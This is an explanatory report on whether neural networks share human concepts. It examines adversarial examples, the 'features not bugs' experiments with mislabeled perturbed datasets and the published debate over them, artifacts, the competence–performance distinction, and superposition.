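# Non-robust features, texture bias and shortcuts: do neural networks hold humanlike concepts?

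## What it would mean for a network to share a human concept

Artificial neural networks are computer systems that learn tasks from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some sort photographs into kinds such as "dog" or "school bus", while others, called language models, continue text and answer questions. Their answers mostly match people's on everyday material, but researchers have built inputs on which they differ. A change too faint for anyone to notice can flip a network's label for a photograph. Many networks identify an animal by its skin texture where people use its shape, and some rely on accidental regularities in their training examples. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what these failures show. The networks may never have had the concept "dog", only something that usually coincides with it, or they may have the concept but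 detect dogs in an odd way.

In this report, a concept is an ability to sort things into a kind and draw inferences about that kind. This is close to the abilities view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from everything else and draw certain inferences about them. Other philosophers hold that concepts are mental representations or abstract meanings. The abilities view is useful for comparing people with machines because it leaves open what has to happen inside them.

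### How a network learns to sort

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the total and sends the output to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first inputs are pixel values and the final outputs are scores, one for each label on a fixed list. During training, a formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label for each photograph, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce that distance across millions of examples. The labels don't specify what makes a dog a dog, so the network can learn to use any property of the pixels that reduces the loss.

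Language models learn in the same way from a different task. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" the highest probability. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to reason that because training rewarded next-token prediction, predicting tokens is all the model does. The training task explains how the weights came about, but it doesn't describe what the finished network computes.

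A feature is a measurable property of an input that a network computes and can use to make decisions, such as a furry texture in an image or whether the subject of a sentence is plural. An internal representation is the pattern of activity inside the network that carries such a property, though researchers who study the insides of language models often call the pattern itself a "feature". Millière and Buckner say that to count as a representation of something, a pattern must reliably carry information about it, and the network must use that information. To test whether the information is there, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the property from the network's activity. To test whether the network uses it, they alter the activity and look for the matching change in behavior. For example, if a model writes "the keys is" after researchers erase the trace of "plural",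 the model was using that information.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a well-known activation pattern in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern becomes active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present. When researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence of something that works like a concept, because one internal state links many presentations of the same thing and also drives what the model does next.

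A perturbation is a deliberate, usually tiny, change to an input. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misjudges it, while people typically see no relevant difference. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reproduces the standard illustration, a perturbed photograph of a panda that a network labeled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

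### Same things, same cues, same inferences

It is hard to say whether that network had our concept of a panda, partly because "same concept" can mean several things. It can mean that two parties pick out the same things, that they detect those things by the same cues, or that they draw the same inferences about something once they have classified it.

People often match on one of these and differ on another. One birdwatcher knows a wren by its song and another by its upright tail, so they pick out the same birds by different cues. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" pick out the same man, but a reader who has never connected the two names will draw conclusions about Orwell that they don't draw about Blair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people's beliefs about almost any kind of thing differ, so a theory that ties a concept to everything a person believes about the thing has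 trouble explaining how two people ever share one. Sharing some core of inferences has to be enough, but there is no agreed way to decide which inferences belong to that core.

Suppose a woman who cannot see color sorts ripe peaches from unripe ones by smell and has never made a mistake. Then someone sprays a crate of hard, green peaches with perfume, and she puts them all with the ripe ones. Does she lack the concept "ripe"?

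The first half of this story has a counterpart in nature. *Fruit scent and observer colour vision shape food-selection strategies* (Melin, Nevo and colleagues, 2019) studied 75 wild capuchin monkeys in Costa Rica, some of them red–green colorblind. The colorblind monkeys sniffed fruit in 38.8% of the data points and the others in 28.6%. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the species of fruit. The study measured sniffing, not concepts, but both groups are looking for the same thing, food, even though they rely on different senses to find it.

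The woman wrongly calls the perfumed peaches ripe, and her reaction to the mistake would show what she means by "ripe". If she bites into one and complains that the smell fooled her, she was treating smell as *evidence* of ripeness, and she means what everyone else means: soft, sweet, ready to eat, likely to rot by next week. If she insists that the peaches are ripe even though they are hard, because being ripe is just smelling like this, then her category is really "fragrant fruit", which coincided with ours until the perfume was added. She would sort the peaches the same way in either case, so we can't tell from her mistake alone which concept she has.

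Sorters who can see color can be fooled too, for instance by a red lamp over the table. Being fooled by a well-chosen trick isn't enough to show that someone lacks a concept, because by that standard nobody would have any concepts.

People can overrule their first impressions. Psychologists have asked people about a dog that a surgeon alters to look like a raccoon, and most people, even children, answer that it is still a dog. They sort quickly by typical appearance, but on reflection they go by what they believe makes a dog a dog. An ordinary image classifier has no comparable ability. It produces its scores and stops, and it can't revise them in response to an explanation. Buckner discusses the hypothesis that classifiers capture human judgments about what things *look like* but lack the resources to distinguish this from what things *are*. If that's right, a classifier shares one part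 of a human concept and lacks another, so it would be misleading to answer simply yes or no when asked whether it has the concept.

### The argument for alien concepts

An alien concept is a network's category that agrees with a human one on ordinary cases but differs from it on others in ways people would not accept. The argument that networks have such concepts goes like this:

1. On ordinary inputs, a network's behavior agrees with people's.
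2. On some constructed inputs, it diverges from people's.
3. The divergence reveals the category that the network really uses.
4. So that category is not ours.

David Krueger, an AI researcher and the founder of the organization Evitable, stated this view plainly in a 2026 blog post on reasons not to trust AI. He calls "alien concepts" one of the most startling ways in which AI systems differ from people. He cites adversarial inputs as a primary piece of evidence, and adds that the problem persists even where a system otherwise seems to grasp the concept well. The practical worry is that although we learn a good deal about how a person would handle new cases when they pass the bar exam, we learn less when an AI system passes it.

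*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more formal version of that worry. It considers all the strings of text relevant to a concept such as "haiku", and the set of ways people actually interpret the concept, rightly or wrongly. The set of human interpretations is small because people misunderstand things in structured ways, so a short exam is enough to test people's understanding. For example, almost anyone who can define a haiku correctly can also recognize one. But the exam works only if the test-taker's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. A network could misunderstand haiku in a way no person ever has, pass the exam, and still make mistakes that the exam didn't test for.

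This is a good reason not to treat agreement on ordinary inputs as proof of a shared concept, but it doesn't show that disagreement on strange inputs proves the concepts are different. That conclusion depends on the argument's third premise, which has most of the problems.

Philosophers have raised the same difficulty about frogs. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and occasionally a bee triggers it too. If the state represents whatever triggers it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog has never been mistaken. Taken strictly, the third premise treats networks this way. The perturbed panda belongs to the network's category "gibbon", and what looked like an error was a correct application of a peculiar concept. Millière and Buckner explain that most naturalistic theories of representation avoid this result by appealing to function. A state represents whatever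 evolution or learning selected it to track, and it malfunctions when something else triggers it. Training a network is a form of selection, so networks can make mistakes too.

The appeal to function lets us say that the network made a mistake, but not whether its internal state has the function of tracking pandas or the pixel patterns typical of pandas. The two nearly always appeared together in the training photographs, so training rewarded the network equally for tracking either one.

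The conclusion also depends on whether sharing a concept means using the same cues or picking out the same things. If the divergence shows only that a network uses unfamiliar cues, the network may still pick out the same things we do, just as the woman who sorts by smell may. But if a network's pattern of failures is odd enough, the word "concept" may stop being useful. The abstract of a 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, describes the successes and failures of current models as unlike those of any natural intelligence, and suggests that the contrast brings out something essential in what we mean by "concept".

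### Performance and competence

To interpret strange failures, cognitive scientists commonly distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected this distinction. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced it to explain why fluent speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" or get lost in a sentence with too many nested clauses. They know the grammar, but a slip or a shortage of working memory gets in the way. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

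Developmental psychologists often use the distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When they watch a puppet show in which an object floats in midair, they stare longer, as if surprised. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the syntax.

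Firestone wants the same care for machines, which means putting human limits on the machine, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a task that suits it. One of his examples concerns how small a piece of a photograph can get before it becomes unrecognizable. People can identify an airplane from a patch showing the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapses if the patch is slightly smaller. The experimenters had chosen these patches using human subjects. Networks tested on the same patches declined gradually, and the experimenters concluded that human recognition works in a fundamentally different way. When another team used patches selected for the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply. Firestone grants that the need for different patches suggests people and networks find different features informative, but he considers this a shallower difference than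 the one the experimenters claimed.

In Firestone's other main example, machines do much worse than people. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network could not get significantly above chance after a million. It's hard to blame the test, because the pictures were simple, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings can manage a similar task. Firestone concludes that networks of that design probably differ deeply from people.

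Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the distinction to language models. To avoid assuming that a model "knows" anything, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe two errors. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a failed test always means a missing competence. A model asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence may answer wrongly, even though it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability when researchers measure this directly. The question also tests the ability to comment on grammar, which a model doesn't need in order to track grammar. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is assuming that a model can't be competent if its method differs from ours. A model can be competent at addition if it uses a general procedure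 no human uses, but not if it looks up memorized sums, because it will then fail on new ones.

"Ideal conditions" is so vague that someone could blame any failure on circumstances. Anyone who uses this defense has to name a specific constraint, remove it, and show that the failure goes away.

### What the evidence has to decide

A reader of Krueger's post asked whether adversarial failures come from alien concepts or from differences in how people and machines process sensory input. The reader thought the sensory problem might be fixable but the conceptual one might not be. Krueger called this a good point and knew of no research that addressed the question in those terms. Much existing research is still relevant, but researchers have to distinguish between three explanations, each of which fits a single mislabeled image of a panda.

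One possible explanation for a network labeling an image differently from a human is that it has a different concept. If so, the difference should persist under fairer tests and with better input. It should also affect more than the label, so the system should treat the perturbed panda as it treats gibbons in everything else it does.

Another reading is that the network has our concept but a different detector for it, like the woman with the peaches. If so, changing the cues available in training should make it sort things more as we do, and any inferences it can draw should look normal even when the detector has misfired. This reading is hard to test on a pure image classifier, which draws no observable inferences and may have nothing beyond the detector.

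The remaining possibility is a failure of performance, in which the network already has what it needs to answer correctly but something about the test prevents it from doing so. In that case, changing the set of permitted answers or allowing more computation should be enough to recover the right answer without retraining. A probe that finds the right answer inside the network would support this explanation but not prove it, since a network can carry information that it never uses.

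## Imperceptible features that predict the right label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a network labeled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest pixel change that would make the network switch to it. The search succeeded for every image they tried. In one set of examples, the altered pictures look the same as the originals to a person, but the network labels all of them "ostrich".

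The perturbations also worked on networks they weren't designed for. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They designed perturbations against a network trained on the first half and enlarged them somewhat. A network trained on the second half misread 43% of the perturbed digits, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same strength. This result was hard to reconcile with their guess that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, because two networks trained on different images have no obvious reason to share the same pockets.

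*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, based on the weighted sum that each unit in a network computes. If an attacker changes each of a unit's n inputs by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. A photograph supplies many thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. Networks that learn the same task also end up with similar weights, which would explain why one perturbation fools several of them. In one test, when a simple classifier and a deeper network both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

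Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts" and compared them to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only on natural images.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known challenge to this picture. It argues that the patterns a perturbation alters are real regularities in ordinary photographs, and that networks use them because they help predict the right label.

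### A thousand weak cues

A pattern can be very reliable and also easy to reverse. Suppose a program has to sort pictures into two kinds, numbered +1 and −1, using 1,000 weak cues. Each cue is a number with a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the right label and a standard deviation (its typical spread) of 1. The sign of a single cue matches the label only about 54% of the time, little better than guessing. But if the cues vary independently, averaging them cancels most of the noise. The average still has a mean of 0.1 in the right direction, but its standard deviation is only 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Because the mean is now about three times the standard deviation, the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

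Now someone shifts every cue by 0.2 against the label. That is only a fifth of each cue's normal spread, so no single cue looks unusual. But the average now leans 0.1 toward the wrong label, and the program gets about 99.9% of its answers wrong.

The example follows one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), where the program also has one conspicuous cue. This cue is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A shift of 0.2 can't change its sign, so a program that used only this cue would be right 95% of the time with or without an attacker, but it would give up the last few points of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any program that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack, however much training data it has.

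### Useful, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues turned this idea into definitions. They again assume two labels, with y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, and they rescale each feature so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 across the data. E stands for the average over all images and their labels.

A feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label, which means that for some ρ greater than 0:

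E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

A feature is *robustly useful* if this still holds after an attacker has done their worst. Let Δ(x) be the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may apply to x, such as all changes below a certain size. Then for some γ greater than 0:

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A *useful, non-robust* feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above 0 but doesn't meet the second for any γ ≥ 0. The average of the 1,000 weak cues is an example. After rescaling, its usefulness is about 0.95, but the attacker's shift of 0.2 reduces that to −0.95. The conspicuous cue's usefulness starts slightly lower, at 0.90, but the same shift reduces it only to 0.70.

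Ordinary training lowers the loss by making the weighted sum of the features agree better with the label, so a feature counts only for as much as it helps on unperturbed images. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches at each step for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that perturbed image. Relying on the average of the weak cues then increases the loss more than it reduces it.

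### Three altered datasets

If fragile features in the photographs cause the problem, then removing them should help, even if the training method stays the same. Nobody has a list of these features to edit out, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck".

For each training photograph, they recorded the activity in the robust network's last layer before the output, which contains the features the network uses to classify images. Then they picked a second photograph at random and adjusted its pixels, step by step, until it produced nearly the same activity as the first. They gave the result the first photograph's label. Because they had picked the second photograph without regard to that label, anything left over from it didn't help predict the label,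 and the useful information came from the features the robust network had responded to.

Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacker. It classified 85.4% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could perturb them slightly. A network trained on the original photographs scored 95.3% and 4.5%. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter, and the new network scored 87.7% without an attacker and 0.8% with one.

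However, the filter lets some non-robust features through. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, rebuilt the "robust" dataset, trained a network on it, and attacked that network with somewhat larger perturbations. Its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network stayed at 61.6%. Further tests suggested that the network had learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to lack them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset alone doesn't determine which features a network will use.

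The other two datasets test the opposite claim, that non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues built them as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. They chose a target label for each photograph. For one dataset they drew it at random. For the other they always took the next class on the list, so every bird got the target "cat" and every deer got "dog".
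3. They perturbed the photograph to make the network give it the target label. On CIFAR-10 they kept the change so small that, spread evenly, it would alter each color value by less than 1% of its range.
4. They replaced the true label with the target.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on the original, unperturbed test photographs with their true labels.

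To a person, almost everything in these datasets looks mislabeled. Someone who learned from the fixed-target version would see thousands of birds labeled "cat", learn to call birds cats, and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The new networks did much better. The table gives their accuracy on the ordinary test sets, including the one for Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of larger animal photographs sorted into nine groups.

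| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the groups are uneven, and 118 of the 203 original classes they combine are kinds of dog.

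In the fixed-target images, the pictures labeled "cat" all show birds, and only the faint pattern that the perturbation added has to do with cats. A network that learned this pattern then recognized photographs of real cats, so the pattern must also occur in those photographs and can't be just a weak spot in the first network.

The fixed-target network scored lower than the random-target one, but its result is more informative because it could have relied entirely on visible cues. Those cues are useless in training when the labels are random, but they predict the training label very well when every bird is labelled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues checked how much the network relied on them by scoring it against shifted test labels, so that "cat" counted as the right answer for a bird. It got 16.2% on the shifted labels and 43.7% on the true ones, so it had relied more on the faint cues than on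 the obvious ones. They also built a version of the training set using perturbations designed against an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. A network trained on those images learned what a person would have learned, scoring 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the true ones.

### Why one perturbation fools many networks

These results may also explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw with the two halves of the digit collection. If a pattern is common in photographs of cats, it will turn up in any large sample of them, and networks trained on separate samples will tend to learn it. A perturbation that adds the pattern to a photograph of a bird will then fool all of them. In the example with 1,000 weak cues, every accurate program relies on those cues, so the same shift of 0.2 defeats them all.

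Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-target CIFAR-10 images, which they had made using a sixth network. The more a design learned from these images, the more often the sixth network's perturbations fooled an ordinarily trained network of that design. This correlation is based on only five designs, but one would expect it if the designs differ in how readily they learn the same features.

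### The exchange in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the paper and published six comments with replies. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first, but each independently rebuilt mislabeled datasets and got the same effect. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no attempt at replication failed. The dispute was about how to interpret the results.

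Visible features might explain some of the random-target result. A perturbation that pushes a photograph toward "cat" may also make it very slightly more catlike in ordinary, visible ways. With random labels, the other visible cues cancel out across the dataset, so a network could learn from this small but consistent change. To measure this leakage, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) trained a simple classifier on the random-target images using only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh describes this as at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points, but 88% is the Restricted ImageNet result. The total on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, and guessing alone would score 10%. On the fixed-target images, the same method scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no leakage there and accepted that non-robust features plausibly explain most of that result.

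The original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied to all the comments in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They agreed with this one that leakage was a real concern, and said it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target dataset, in which the visible cues point to the wrong answer.

Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), found a gap in the definitions. It looked at simple features for telling trucks from frogs and found none that was both useful and fragile by itself. Combining many weak features produced one that was, much as in the example of the 1,000 cues. Mixing one robust, visible cue with one fragile cue that predicts nothing also worked. This mixture meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its usefulness comes from the visible cue. The original team agreed that their definition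 allows this but pointed out that their experiment rules it out. An attacker would flip only the useless part of the mixture, so a network trained on the fixed-target images would attach the visible part to the wrong label and fail the test. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the formulas express, and Goh calls finding a better definition an open problem.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that networks can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was about 63% accurate, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training photographs. Wallace then discarded the photographs it had labeled correctly and trained a new network on the 18,768 it had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network classified 49.7% of the ordinary test set correctly. In another experiment, a network that could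 classify handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled an "8". A second network trained on those pictures and labels then classified real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace argues that the labels contain information about the network that produced them, and that the mislabeled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues work the same way.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to their own view. A half-trained network might call any picture with a green background a frog. A new network trained on its mistakes will learn to associate green with frogs, which often gives the right answer on real photographs. Wallace's result does show that learning from wrong labels isn't by itself a sign of imperceptible features. But the labels in Wallace's datasets came from a network, so they could carry the information. In the fixed-target dataset the labels came from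 a rule, so any correct information about cats had to come from the perturbation.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, further challenged the paper's title by producing perturbations that fooled their intended network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for standard perturbations. A network trained on a fixed-target dataset made from them classified 2.8% of the ordinary test set correctly, against 33.2% with standard perturbations. So these perturbations exploited quirks of a single network and contained almost nothing useful for recognizing real images.

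Nakkiran also trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the training labels wrong. This task seems to offer almost no hidden cues. Yet once the network had memorized the wrong labels, changing each pixel by a tiny amount reversed its answer on almost every test image. This didn't happen if training stopped before that point.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing the bugs would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features, and that they had never meant to deny that bugs exist. They also noted that the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing were the ones that didn't carry over to other networks, as their explanation of shared errors predicts.

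Both kinds of adversarial example exist, and Crawford and colleagues estimated how often standard attacks produce each. They tested perturbations on four copies of the attacked network, trained from different random starting points, and counted a perturbation as a bug if it barely affected the copies. By their loosest criterion, bugs made up about 40% of successful attacks when no color value could change by more than 3/255 of its range, but only 0.2% when the limit was 8/255.

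They also flipped, cropped, rotated and recolored the perturbed images slightly, as they had done with ordinary images during training. This restored the right label 86% of the time for perturbations of Nakkiran's kind, but less than 5% of the time for standard perturbations. The errors caused by Nakkiran's kind look like performance failures, since the network could classify the picture and an accident of presentation prevented it from doing so. The errors caused by standard perturbations are more stable, and nothing in these tests suggests that the network had the right label available.

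### What counts as a small change

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a simple mathematical case in which they could identify exactly where the vulnerability comes from. Two classes of points form bell-shaped clouds, or Gaussian distributions, centered on +μ and −μ. The same matrix Σ describes how widely both classes spread in each direction. The best classifier labels a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives heavy weight to directions in which the points hardly vary, even if the classes differ only slightly along them.

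Suppose the two classes average +1 and −1 on one measurement, with a standard deviation of 1, and +0.1 and −0.1 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first measurement alone would give the right answer 84% of the time. The second would almost never be wrong, so the classifier gives it 250 times as much weight. Moving a point by 0.2 along the second measurement makes a typical member of one class look like a typical member of the other. This change is huge in standard deviations, at ten, but small to someone who measures both directions on the same scale.

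Limits on attackers' perturbations measure size the same way in every direction, as a rough stand-in for what people can see. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total amount of spread, an attacker can do the least damage when the points spread equally in all directions, because then the two ways of measuring agree. They also proved that adversarial training finds the correct class averages but overestimates the spread, by the largest proportion in the narrowest directions. In the example, it treats the second measurement as noisier than it is and gives it less weight. They describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because the change is small only by a standard that people chose, which ordinary training doesn't use.

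The fixed-target experiment bears directly on whether classifiers have missed the "true underlying concepts". The network's only correct information about cats came from patterns too faint for people to notice, at least in normal viewing. From these patterns, it learned to classify 43.7% of new photographs as people would. The patterns are evidence of a cat in roughly the way that smell is evidence of a ripe peach, although researchers dispute whether they belong to the animals or are artifacts of how images and networks work. As with the perfumed peaches, we can't tell from its answers alone whether the network treats the pattern as a sign of a cat or as what makes something a cat.

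Because imperceptible features can predict the right label, a network trained to agree with people may not rely on the features people use. The loss falls by the same amount whether a correct answer comes from a cat's ears or from a faint pattern across its fur. Training may even favor the faint patterns. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reports that, on three standard image collections, ordinary training mainly learned non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed these and strengthened the robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that people who want a network to rely on the ears must build that preference into its training.

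## Rival explanations of the imperceptible features

Networks can learn to recognize cats from patterns too faint for people to notice, but it is unclear what these patterns are. They may be real properties of cats that human eyes miss, or by-products of the way networks learn. They may also have little to do with cats, and work by accidentally activating features that the network uses for something else. Some researchers consider the whole set of images that a network classifies as cats, rather than individual patterns, and argue that this set is so large that every other image lies close to it. These explanations lead to different views of the network's concepts, although several could be true together.

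### Real patterns that people cannot see

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about learning from experience. Something is grue if it is green before a certain future time, t, or blue after it. Every emerald that anyone has examined has been green, and so also grue. The evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first predicts that emeralds will be green after t and the second predicts that they will be blue. Everyone expects green, and Goodman asked what justifies this.

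We can't dismiss "grue" as a rigged word just because its definition mentions a time. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t, green after) would have to mention a time to define "green", as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we have long been in the habit of using it to make predictions. W. V. Quine tried to explain the habit by arguing that evolution shaped our senses to notice properties that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

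Buckner argues that adversarial examples reopen the question of which categories support good predictions. Evolution may explain why green seems natural to us, but it doesn't follow that only natural-seeming categories support them. Quine himself expected mature sciences to outgrow our inborn sense of similarity, and a network may start from a different one. Buckner compares this to birds with a type of color-detecting cell that people lack. Plumage that looks drab to people can have a real pattern that is striking to these birds, and a mating display may depend on it.

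"Grue" behaves like an alien concept because it applies to the same things as "green" in every case so far, but to different things later. The faint patterns, by contrast, kept predicting the right label on new photographs and failed only when someone tampered with the image. If they are real properties of cats, the network has found an unfamiliar cue to a familiar category. A person with sharper eyes could use the same cue and still mean by "cat" what other people mean.

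Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans. But the formal definition requires only that a small perturbation can reverse the feature, so a thin but visible line could meet it.

### Lens flares and other artifacts

A pattern in a photograph can be a good predictor without being a property of the thing photographed. You can use a lens flare to work out where the sun is, but its bright discs are produced by the lens and wouldn't be visible to someone standing in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest on a cycling route in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably brought on a visual migraine. The migraine's jagged shimmer predicted the forest perfectly but wasn't part of it. Buckner calls these patterns artifacts and argues that they are neither noise nor a true signal.

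Buckner proposes two ways to detect artifacts in networks. One is to train many different learning methods on the same data and see which features recur. The other is to intervene on the system that detects the feature. For example, if a person sees a shimmer in a forest and it disappears when a pill stops their migraine, the shimmer came from the migraine, because the pill didn't change the trees.

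Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran a test of the first kind. They held that a truly useful feature should help under several ways of learning. The experiments with mislabeled images had used only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. Li and colleagues added three self-supervised methods, which learn from the images alone. In contrastive learning, the network learns to produce similar internal activity for two altered copies of the same photograph. In masked image modeling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion modeling, it learns to remove noise.

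They filtered photographs as Ilyas and colleagues had. They used an adversarially trained network to get robust features, and an ordinary network, with only slight changes to the images allowed, to get non-robust ones. They then used each method to train new networks on the filtered images, and fitted a linear probe to read the class from each network's activity. The table gives the probe's accuracy as a share of what the same method achieved with the original photographs. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of images in 200 classes.

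| Collection and learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 79.1% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, lowest of the four methods | 79.1% | 30.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues give 13.4% as the lowest result for non-robust features on Tiny-ImageNet, although their figure for contrastive learning is lower. By either figure, non-robust features lost most of their usefulness there when the learning method changed, while robust features did not. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method.

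Another explanation is that the self-supervised methods missed patterns that were really there. Without labels, nothing directs a network toward a faint pattern. A network trained to fill in missing patches gains most from learning what is plainly visible, and contrastive learning crops and recolors its images so heavily that it may destroy the pattern. The reverse test counts against this explanation. When Li and colleagues trained new networks on non-robust features extracted from a contrastive network, a contrastive one reached 60.0% accuracy, but a supervised one reached only 18.7%, even though it had labels.

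However, the methods are not completely separate. An attack designed for the contrastive training task lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack directly on the labels lowered it to 0.8%. When Li and colleagues used the simplest form of the contrastive attack, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

A feature may also be real even if only one method can detect it. Touch cannot detect color, but the red of a tomato is still useful for finding tomatoes. Similarly, some plumage is visible only to some birds.

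Even if the patterns are artifacts, that wouldn't make the network's category alien. Someone who locates the sun in photographs by looking for lens flares does find the sun, but their method depends on the equipment and will fail if a better lens prevents the flares. Similarly, a network that relies on artifacts would pick out cats, but by a cue that isn't a property of the cats themselves.

### Crosstalk between overlapping features

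Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 500 units can fit only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If a network uses these extra directions, activating one feature slightly activates the others that overlap with it, but this interference stays small as long as only a few features are active at once.

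Let aᵢ be how strongly an input activates feature i, and let fᵢ be that feature's direction, with length 1. When the network reads off a target feature t, it gets:

aₜ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fₜ), summed over every other feature i

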